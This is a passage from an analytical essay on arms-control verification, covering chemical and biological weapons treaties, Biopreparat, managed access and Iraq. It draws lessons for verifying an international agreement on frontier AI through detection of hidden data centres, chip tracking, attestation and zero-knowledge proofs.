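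*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested such an inspection after the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018, instead of launching air strikes a week later. The paper also questions the choice of one target, a research centre at Barzah. OPCW inspectors had visited the centre five months earlier and reported nothing that broke the treaty. The United States had little reason to expect a different result from another visit, whether the inspectors had been right or had missed something.

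The IAEA's complementary access avoids some of this, because the agency requests it as part of its ordinary work and no government has to make an accusation. That may make it the more useful precedent for AI, since a right that only a rival government can trigger could easily go unused.

### How a hidden data centre might come to light

Inspectors cannot ask to enter an undeclared data centre until somebody suspects that it exists. Several recent studies have used public figures on chips and power to estimate how likely somebody is to suspect such a site, but they have no record of finding deliberately hidden sites to test their estimates against.

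Electricity use is the simplest clue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip for data centres, need about 130 megawatts. It also cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. The table scales the 130-megawatt figure to smaller sites and shows how long each would need for a training run, assuming the same average of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip as in the sampling example above.

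| H100s at the site | Power | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 8 years | 79 years |

A site that could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month would use as much power as a small city, so a grid operator would find it hard to overlook. A site of 10,000 chips would be harder to detect. It could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a month, yet hundreds of ordinary data centres and many factories each use a similar amount of power.

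Power use is also becoming a weaker signal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, computing that takes 130 megawatts today would take about 32 in three years. If developers also needed a third as much computing each year for the same ability, the demand would fall to under 6 megawatts in two years. A hidden site might not have the newest chips or the best methods, so its power use might fall more slowly, but these figures suggest that a search based on power alone would not work for long.

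Satellite images can add to the evidence, because large data centres need substations and cooling equipment and give off heat that shows in infrared. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues recommend combining these images with inspections of suspect sites. They also suggest asking the companies that supply data centres, because an operator has to buy many specialised components besides chips. For declared sites, they propose checking buildings against their drawings, as the IAEA does, to make sure that a data centre does not contain a second, unreported one.

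Sales records can show that chips are missing, but not where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that the owning company is identifiable for 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced. Researchers could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The study uses that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

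This limit is loose, because a million chips would be enough for ten sites of 100,000, though they may equally be spread among thousands of small and innocent owners. It is also possible to know which company owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hiding a site equivalent to 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but that nobody can rule it out with full confidence. It is hard to estimate from public information how small a site intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods.

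Combining methods helps because each misses different sites. If three independent methods each found half of all hidden sites, together they would miss only one in eight. In practice they would be less independent, because a government that controls its grid operator, customs records and airspace can limit several of them at once.

People are harder for a state to control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that inspectors could interview a data centre's researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors. It also proposes whistleblower programmes, and argues that some insiders would probably come forward, because states would sign such a strict agreement only if concern about AI were widespread. This seems plausible in a country where people can leave and speak freely. But the Soviet biological weapons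 programme employed thousands of people and stayed largely hidden for more than a decade, so silence from insiders would be weak evidence that a closed country was complying.

Splitting a training run across several sites would make each building less conspicuous in power use and satellite images, but it would not reduce the total number of chips, so sales records would still show the same gap. The sites would also have to exchange updates to the model. One full copy of a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. Regular transfers of that size between the same places might attract attention, although data centres exchange large amounts of encrypted data for ordinary reasons. Inspectors could look for matching fingerprints of the weights at different sites, but only if the chips were declared and kept the logs that Shavit proposed.

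National intelligence agencies would probably supply many of the best leads, as they did at Yongbyon, but their information can be wrong or serve a government's own purposes. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States and Britain claimed that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors, who had returned to Iraq, reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of this and that documents about an alleged uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. They were right, but could not prevent the war. Like the IAEA, an AI inspectorate would need its own analysts, who could clear a suspect as well as investigate one.

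Inspectors would also need to get in quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to five days before they gain access. An operator could not easily remove 100,000 chips in that time, but could erase the records of what the chips had computed much faster. An AI agreement would need a shorter timetable, or at least a duty to preserve those records from the moment of notice, much as the Convention requires a state to record vehicles leaving the site before inspectors arrive.

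## The Biological Weapons Convention and restraint without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention gives no inspector the right to ask to enter a building, which is the last step in every method of finding hidden activity described so far. Its members rely instead on their own laws, on questions to one another, and on the United Nations.

### How the treaty works without inspectors

Article II gave each party nine months to destroy its biological weapons or convert them to peaceful use, and Article III forbids parties to help anyone else acquire them. Article IV requires each party to ban and prevent such weapons on its own territory, which extends the ban to laboratories, companies and individuals. Britain passed its law in 1974, before the treaty took effect. The US Congress did not make it a crime to develop or possess biological weapons until 1990, fifteen years after the United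 States ratified the treaty. No international body checks how well governments enforce these laws.

Under Article V, a party that has doubts about another can raise them privately or ask for a formal meeting of all the parties. Cuba requested the first such meeting in 1997, after accusing the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft. The United States replied that the pilot had only released smoke to signal his position. After several months of study, the chairman reported that the parties could not reach a definite conclusion. A meeting that Russia requested in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine also ended without agreement.

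Article VI lets a party complain to the UN Security Council, and the other parties have promised to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into itself. When Russia asked for an investigation in November 2022, only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal would have failed even without the vetoes, because it needed nine votes in favour.

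The UN Secretary-General's power to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack dates from the 1980s and does not depend on the treaty. Any UN member can report an attack, and the Secretary-General can send a team without waiting for the Security Council. He has no standing inspectorate, so he draws on experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. He also needs the consent of the country where the team will work. Syria asked for an investigation in March 2013, but the team did not arrive until August because Syria and the UN could not agree on where it could go. The team then confirmed the use of sarin, a chemical weapon, near Damascus. The Secretary-General has yet to use this power to investigate a biological attack. It covers only the use of weapons, so he could not send a team to a laboratory merely because a government suspected it of developing them.

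The only regular flow of information comes from the confidence-building measures, which the parties agreed in 1986 and expanded in 1991. The forms cover laboratories, biodefence, outbreaks, relevant laws, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. Until 2021, fewer than half of the parties sent a return in any year. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, cites the Implementation Support Unit's 2025 annual report, which counted 113 returns, or about 60 per cent of the membership. But 74 governments restricted their returns, leaving 39 open to the public.

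The Implementation Support Unit, which collects the returns, began with three staff in 2007 and now has about four. Even if every party submitted complete returns, the unit would have no mandate to analyse them or to question a government about them. Each party has to do that for itself, and few have the staff.

### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention named the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States to hold its official documents. While the treaty was coming into force, Soviet leaders were expanding their biological weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 they set up Biopreparat, which appeared to develop vaccines and other medical products, but much of its work was weapons research on plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases.

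Ken Alibek, a former first deputy director of Biopreparat, estimated that it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak, and that the whole Soviet programme, including military and agricultural institutes, employed about 60,000. He had run a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that he said could make 300 tonnes of anthrax powder in ten months of wartime production. These are one insider's figures, but American specialists who later helped dismantle the plant found that it was built on that scale.

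The first strong evidence of the programme came from an accident. On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. This was plausible, because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people can catch it by eating infected animals. Some American scientists still found the explanation convincing in 1988, when Soviet doctors presented it in the United States.

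Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies after the KGB seized the hospital records. In 1993 they and American colleagues published evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, then mapped where the victims had been on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip extending about four kilometres downwind from the laboratory, and farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Meselson's team estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram of spores, perhaps only a few milligrams.

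In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a programme far larger than Western intelligence agencies had assumed. Britain and the United States kept the matter private, partly to avoid weakening the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and pressed him for access. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had prepared the sites in advance and denied having a weapons programme, but the experts found large fermenters and aerosol test chambers that made little sense for the peaceful work the hosts described.

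President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak and ordered an end to offensive work. Alibek left for the United States the same year. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open sites to one another, starting with non-military ones. Western teams visited former Biopreparat sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited American and British ones. The three governments could not agree on rules for visiting military sites, and the process stopped in the mid-1990s.

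Western inspectors never reached the main Russian military laboratories, at Yekaterinburg, Kirov and Sergiev Posad. In October 2024 the *Washington Post* published satellite images of new construction at Sergiev Posad, including buildings with features typical of high-containment laboratories. Such buildings can be used for vaccine research or weapons research, and the images cannot show which.

### Six years of negotiation on verification

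In September 1991, with Pasechnik's account still mostly secret, the treaty's third review conference asked government experts to study whether verification was technically possible. The group, known as VEREX, met from 1992 to 1993 and assessed 21 measures. It considered how much each measure would reveal, whether it could separate banned work from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it would affect research and commercial secrets.

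| Type of measure | The 21 measures VEREX studied |
|---|---|
| Monitoring information | Scientific publications; legislation; data on transfers and production; sharing of information among states |
| Reports by states | Declarations; notifications |
| Remote sensing | Satellites; aircraft; sensors on the ground |
| Inspection from outside a site | Sampling; observation; auditing |
| Visits and inspection inside a site | Exchange visits; interviews; visual inspection; identification of key equipment; auditing; sampling; medical examination |
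| Continuous monitoring | By instruments; by resident staff |

The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could increase confidence in compliance. For example, an inspector can compare a plant's declaration with its equipment and purchase records. A special conference in 1994 accepted the report and set up a negotiating group open to all parties, which worked from 1995 to 2001 on a legally binding protocol.

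In March 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-containment laboratories, certain vaccine plants and some work on listed diseases. A new organisation in The Hague would have visited randomly selected declared sites at two weeks' notice, with the host deciding how much access to give. It could also have investigated suspicious outbreaks and facilities. A facility investigation would have needed majority approval from the organisation's executive council, whereas a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless the OPCW's council stops it.

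### Why the United States refused

On 25 July 2001 Ambassador Donald Mahley told the negotiators that the United States could not support Tóth's text, even with changes. More than 50 states had just spoken in favour of continuing to work from it. Mahley gave separate reasons, some stronger than others.

He said first that the protocol would not help the United States verify compliance and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons. He thought methods that had worked for other weapons would fail for biological ones because so many ordinary sites could make them. The speed at which bacteria grow supports this argument. A milligram of bacteria becomes a kilogram after 20 doublings, since 2²⁰ is about a million. If the bacteria divide every half hour and have enough nutrients, that takes ten hours. A state could therefore keep a small seed stock, use its fermenters for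 vaccines and clean them before inspectors visited.

Mahley's second objection was that the draft "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". The security concern was mainly about biodefence, because a government that declares which diseases its vaccines and detectors cover also reveals which ones they do not. Drug companies feared that visitors would learn about production strains and processes, some of which they protected by secrecy instead of patents. The protocol had rules on managed access to limit this, but the industry doubted they would be enough.

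The United States also worried that the protocol would weaken export controls. Several developing countries, citing the treaty's promise of peaceful cooperation in Article X, wanted the protocol to limit exporters' right to refuse sales of biological equipment. American officials thought this would give suspect governments a way to obtain what they needed for weapons.

A stricter protocol would have answered Mahley's objection about detection but strengthened his objection about secrecy. American negotiators had themselves pressed for limits on visits and biodefence declarations, which made the text weaker at detecting cheats. The US government concluded that the whole approach was wrong and did not offer a text with a different balance. At the review conference that December, it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate.

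Six weeks after Mahley's statement, the *New York Times* revealed some of America's biodefence projects. In one, government staff bought commercial equipment and built a small plant in Nevada that could have made anthrax, though they produced only harmless substitutes. In another, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The United States had not listed these projects in its yearly confidence-building returns. The Nevada plant supported Mahley's claim that a small programme would be hard to find. It also showed why other governments wanted someone to check work that American officials called defensive.

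The treaty's members decide by consensus, so the American refusal alone was enough to stop the process. CBW Events (2025) notes that the talks could otherwise have continued, as some delegates wanted. Some of those delegates' governments also objected to the text, but the American refusal meant they did not have to defend their objections.

### Whether the protocol would have caught Biopreparat

The protocol would have had its best chance at the largest sites. The Soviet Union would have had to declare several of Biopreparat's laboratories or leave out buildings that satellites could see. If it had declared them, visitors could have asked why a vaccine institute needed chambers for exploding small bombs. The visits of January 1991 suggest that they would still have found no proof. Experienced inspectors left those visits convinced that they had seen a weapons programme, but they couldn't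 prove it, and their hosts had removed incriminating material. The inspectors also had Pasechnik's account to guide them. A random visit in 1980, with the host controlling access, would have been less likely to produce even a strong suspicion.

Iraq offers a better-documented test. From 1991 UN inspectors had powers there far beyond those in the protocol, yet Iraq denied for four years that it had made biological weapons. It claimed that its main production plant, Al Hakam, made animal feed. The breakthrough came from trade records showing that foreign suppliers had sold Iraq about 39 tonnes of the nutrients in which bacteria grow. This was far more than its hospitals could have used, and Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes. In July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents, but it admitted putting them into bombs and missiles only after the official in charge of its weapons programmes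 defected that August.

The Iraqi case counts against the claim that verification cannot work for biology, because inspectors established that the official account was false. But this took a great deal of access and persistence. Tóth's protocol had no regular system for tracking growth media and would not have allowed inspectors to stay in the country for four years.

A prompt investigation at Sverdlovsk might have succeeded without entering the laboratory. Doctors could have examined the victims' lungs within weeks, and the map that Meselson and colleagues drew in the 1990s would have been easier to make in 1979. The protocol provided for such an investigation if the council agreed. The Soviet government would probably have refused entry, but after dozens of anthrax deaths, a refusal would have been harder to defend than its claim that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak.

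The protocol would probably have made a programme of Biopreparat's size harder to hide and easier to challenge, but would not have reliably exposed it. It would have achieved much less against a few dozen people working in a small laboratory. Mahley was therefore right that the protocol could not verify compliance in the strict sense, but his argument was weaker on its supporters' question of whether it was better than nothing.

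### The talks since 2022

For two decades after 2001, the parties avoided the topic of verification and discussed subjects such as laboratory safety and disease surveillance. In December 2022 the ninth review conference created a working group with 60 days of meetings over four years. Compliance and verification is one of its seven subjects. The others include scientific advice, national laws, help for countries under attack, and peaceful cooperation.

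By February 2026, delegates to the working group clearly agreed that the Tenth Review Conference should set up an open-ended body on compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This agreement is the group's main result on verification, but delegates disagreed about what the new body should do. Some governments insisted that only legally binding measures can provide verification, while others wanted to explore a mixture of binding and voluntary ones. The United States proposed verifying only Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the duty to cooperate in peaceful biology.

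The working group has made more progress on institutions. Its draft would create a scientific advisory body, which several governments have wanted, and a mechanism for cooperation and assistance. Some governments regard the two as a single bargain and want them to have equal prominence. The advisory body's smaller committee would have up to 25 experts. In August delegates agreed that the body would report every year, with a compilation for each five-yearly conference. The draft would also enlarge the Implementation Support Unit, but delegates left the number of new posts blank.

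CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, at least informally, by the end of the August session, up from about 75 per cent in February. The figure overstates how close the talks are to success, because delegates accepted each paragraph on condition that they would later agree on the whole, and the chairman had set aside some of the hardest questions, including economic sanctions and whether the new bodies must decide everything by consensus. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that export controls remained deeply contested, as they were in 2001.

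Iran and Russia have raised the most general objections in recent sessions. The United States has held out on particular points, such as letting non-parties like the European Union pay into a cooperation fund. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun discussing privately whether to move work on investigations and scientific advice to the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

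The last session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program* (2026). The parties' annual meeting, on 14 to 16 December, is due to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Even if delegates finish on time, verification is still years away. CBW Events (2025) expected the new bodies to report to the following review conference, due in 2032, and hoped that substantive negotiations would follow, more than 30 years after the United States rejected the protocol.

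### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised diplomats who had heard American governments resist verification since 2001. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) argues that the political signal mattered more than the technical idea. It notes that Russia called the proposal "brilliant", and urges diplomats to press the administration to follow through before its interest fades.

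Little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the United States published no plan and submitted no working paper to the December 2025 talks. It instead held a lunchtime event at the annual meeting, which sat for only one day because Russia had blocked the agenda. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of how AI could help with "implementation, verification, and enforcement". Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, suggested using AI to fill in confidence-building forms, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. When he turned to verification at the end of his speech, he called for new thinking but did not mention AI. In August 2026 the American delegation was again questioning references to legally binding verification.

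The technical case for using software is stronger for sorting information than for judging compliance. Software could translate the yearly returns, compare them with scientific papers and purchasing records, and flag inconsistencies for analysts. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes the older methods of listing dangerous organisms and inspecting facilities as increasingly inadequate on their own. But a system that relied on public returns would have only 39 to work with, and, as Georgetown Security Studies Review points out, it would direct most suspicion at the countries that publish most. A government running a secret programme would also keep the best evidence of it off the internet, and someone would still have to visit the laboratory to settle doubts.

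### What an unverified ban achieves

The convention has not stopped determined governments. South Africa, also a party from the start, ran a secret programme in the 1980s and early 1990s. The US State Department has said in recent annual compliance reports that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes. Both governments deny it, and no international body can check the US claim.

Governments that have pursued biological weapons have done so in secret, which makes the work harder. Soviet officials had to disguise factories as civilian plants and keep most of their own scientists from knowing what colleagues were doing. No government now openly presents biological weapons as a deterrent, as nuclear powers do with their nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell how much of this restraint comes from the treaty, since few generals wanted the weapons to begin with and a government with nuclear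 weapons has little use for biological ones.

The legal effects are easier to trace. Article IV gives governments a reason to pass criminal laws, which police can use against a terrorist or a rogue scientist without any international inspection. The ban also gives governments legal grounds to object when they discover a weapons program. When the British and American governments confronted Gorbachev in 1990, they could accuse him of breaking a treaty. Without the convention, Biopreparat would have been alarming but legal, and Yeltsin would have had no obligation to end it.

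### Voluntary promises about AI

Developers of frontier AI have also made unverified promises, though most are company policies that bind no government. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, protect model weights and share information about risks, and others joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was about half the available points overall and 17 per cent for protecting model weights. A company may score low because it has not disclosed what it does, particularly on security, rather than because it has neglected its promises. The same problem arises in judging a state from its confidence-building return.

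The latest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had an outside auditor. How useful the accord's auditor is will depend on what it can see, who pays for the work, and whether anyone outside the company learns of a bad result.

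A company can also change its promise. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. A new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer that stops alone bears the whole burden and may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. States reasoned similarly when they accepted the Geneva Protocol but reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first.

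Anthropic made the change openly, whereas the Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty while remaining a party to it. But Anthropic's promise was legally much weaker than a treaty. To leave the Biological Weapons Convention, a state must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events forced it to withdraw. Until the notice period ends, it remains bound, and any other party can accuse it of a breach. Anthropic only had to publish a new policy, and no rival company or foreign government had a legal right to object.

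National law can close part of that gap. California's frontier AI act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The act backs a company's promise roughly as Article IV backs a state's, by giving a public authority the power to punish a breach. But the developer decides most of what the framework contains, and can revise it as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change.

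Nixon could give up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union because his advisers thought the United States would lose little. AI companies and their governments expect the most capable models to bring them large profits and military advantages. An unverified promise to do without such models would therefore be much harder to keep than the biological ban once one signatory suspected another of breaking it.

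## Protecting secrets during inspections

An inspection that shows a state is complying with a treaty may also reveal weaknesses that a rival can exploit. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. Vaynman and Volpe later used the same trade-off as their starting point.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that might monitor it. In simplified form, the first state keeps to a deal if:

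chance that cheating comes to light × value of the deal to the state ≥ expected gain from arming − cost of trying

Suppose a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in a year. Success would be worth 50 units, the attempt costs 1, and the deal is worth 10. The expected gain from cheating is 5 − 1 = 4, so the chance of discovery must be at least 40 per cent to deter cheating. Others would discover a successful programme anyway, which accounts for 10 percentage points. Monitors must therefore detect at least a third of the attempts that have not yet succeeded.

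That requirement sets a minimum level of access. There is also a maximum, because a monitoring state that learns too much would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, the two sides cannot agree on inspections.

Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The great powers limited large warships instead, since spies could count them in the shipyards. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile facilities, then decided it could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower methods, including a sensor outside a Soviet factory. The sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without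 revealing the details of other missiles made there.

### Managed access at chemical sites

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to plan for challenge inspections at places such as nuclear weapons stores. Britain tested the idea in six practice inspections. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) describes how inspectors in the early trials had to argue for all their access, and became more suspicious when a building they had argued to enter turned out to be empty.

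British officials then devised "random selective access". At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, they let the inspectors choose any 20 per cent of the bunkers. The hosts covered sensitive features before the team went in, while inspectors checked that nobody carried anything out. At a nuclear weapons plant, the hosts divided one building into about 40 zones and again let the inspectors choose any 20 per cent. One inspector was a nuclear scientist, but Cooper reports that the team could not work out what the building was for.

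This free choice works much better for detecting a large stockpile than for detecting material kept in a single room. If inspectors enter eight of 40 zones, they have a 69 per cent chance of finding material spread over five zones, but only a 20 per cent chance if it is all in one. Cooper's view that the method practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building is therefore too strong.

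The Chemical Weapons Convention made random selection one part of managed access, the rules that let an inspected party shield unrelated secrets while still showing that it complies. In a challenge inspection, managed access works as follows:

1. The host briefs the team and points out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection.
2. The inspectors draw up a plan. The host can propose changes, and the two sides negotiate how much the team may see in each place.
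3. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off data displays.
4. It may restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products, so that the results do not give away other ingredients.
5. It may ask inspectors to choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms inside a sensitive building. In exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.
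6. Where it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing there relates to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look in from the doorway.

A state can invoke national security to protect secrets, but not to hide a violation. The inspection team reports how much access and cooperation the state gave, so covering too much may make the Executive Council more suspicious.

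The chemical industry helped shape these rules. Governments held more than 40 trial inspections during the negotiations, some in commercial plants. Canada, for example, used a Merck Frosst drug plant in Quebec. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reports that the main Western industry associations supported the treaty in principle, met negotiators regularly in Geneva, and submitted joint proposals on verification in June 1991. They particularly wanted a written agreement for each plant that settled in advance what inspectors could see. The final treaty kept such agreements for the more sensitive plants. In several trials, disputes over confidentiality were easier to resolve when inspectors and plant staff cooperated.

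### What inspectors may keep and tell

While managed access controls what inspectors see, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* controls what happens to the information afterwards. The organisation may require only the minimum information it needs, and staff may see confidential material only if their work requires it. Especially sensitive plans and photographs can stay under lock at the plant. Inspectors may not record unrelated information they happen to notice, and their secrecy agreements last for five years after they leave the organisation. According to guidance from the OPCW (2008), each state has the final say on how the organisation classifies the information that state provides.

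If a state alleges a leak, the Director-General must investigate promptly, and can punish staff or, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity. But the annex exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company that loses a trade secret cannot claim compensation from the organisation.

The IAEA has similar rules. Greco explains that a model safeguards agreement forbids the agency, with limited exceptions, to pass what it learns to other states or the public. The agreement also lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors can examine it. The agency sends its detailed reports to member governments in confidence, although those on Iran regularly reach the press. By 1991, IAEA staff had faced few allegations of misconduct, none very significant. Greco was more concerned that too much secrecy would stop the agency from giving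 early warning.

A state can also reject individual IAEA inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced enrichment specialists. The Director General condemned the decision, but the safeguards agreement allowed it. If repeated refusals impede inspections, he can refer the matter to the Board of Governors. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states a similar right but usefully limits it. Once a state has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove an approved inspector from the inspection team.

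### Iraq and Iran

These rules depend on an inspectorate working for all its members and not for one of them. The inspectorate in Iraq did not meet that condition. The UN Special Commission, which the Security Council created in 1991 to remove Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, borrowed staff and intelligence from governments. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. Later that year the Security Council replaced the commission with a body that employed its own inspectors.

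Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The inspectors had good reasons to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question his Special Security Office, which concealed Iraq's weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also protected him. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether accepting an inspection request would endanger the regime.

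Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, but American officials took its obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The first claim is plausible, but the second is harder to accept, because removing Saddam's government had been official US policy since 1998 and complete openness about weapons might not have changed that.

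Iran raised a similar objection in November 2026, arguing that information from inspections of its bombed nuclear sites could guide further attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They told the IAEA's board on 19 November that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out, and that the agency had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

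The Western reply did not address Iran's fear of how the information would be used, which came after one of the four governments had helped to bomb the sites. However, a state that wanted to hide uranium would also have reason to make this objection. Managed access offers little help here, because inspectors need to know where the uranium is, and an attacker would want the same information.

### Checking a computation without seeing it

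An inspection of frontier AI could expose training methods and military work. The most serious risk is theft of the model weights, because an inspector could take a copy home, which is impossible with an enrichment plant. Daley adds that data on chip use could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to confirm, without seeing a developer's work, that it has kept to a limit.

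One method is attestation, in which a chip signs a report on what it has run. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and vouches for a matching public key. When the chip loads a program, it computes a short fingerprint of the code. A monitor sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number, the fingerprint and a result. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old report. If both governments have examined the program and it only counts operations, the result can be as brief as "below the limit".

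Nvidia's H100 chips can already sign reports on their firmware and settings. This feature, designed to reassure customers who rent chips in someone else's data centre, does not measure the size of training runs. Under a treaty, the chip's owner would be the party that might cheat, and would have unlimited time to tamper with the hardware. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company showed that equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the signing keys of some widely used processors, which would allow an owner to forge reports.

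A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer first gives the monitor a fingerprint of its data, code and weights, so that it cannot change them later. It then encodes a record of the whole calculation so that one false step would create errors throughout the record. The monitor checks randomly chosen points, and the developer masks the answers so that they reveal nothing else. If every check succeeds, the chance that the claimed result is false is negligible.

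Zero-knowledge proofs of training still require far too much computation for frontier models. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a proving time of about 15 minutes for one training step of a network with 10 million weights. A model with 100 billion weights is 10,000 times larger, and training it takes many thousands of steps. The proof also covers only the calculation that the developer presents, so it cannot rule out a second run on other chips.

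A less ambitious option is to carry out the partial repeat in Shavit's scheme on a sealed computer inside the data centre, which would report only whether the records matched. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed similar instruments for arms control, which could measure plutonium from a warhead behind an "information barrier" and show only a red or green light. The three parties never used them. As with those instruments, the host would have to be sure that the sealed computer leaked nothing, and the inspectors would have to be sure that the host had not rigged it.

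### When better monitoring helps spies

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach. A series of brief compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. An analyst could combine them with power use, satellite images, job advertisements and published research to estimate when the next model will appear. Governments must also consider what a rival's future AI systems might learn from data the rival stores today. A government that fears such inferences releases less information, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, so the other side demands more access.

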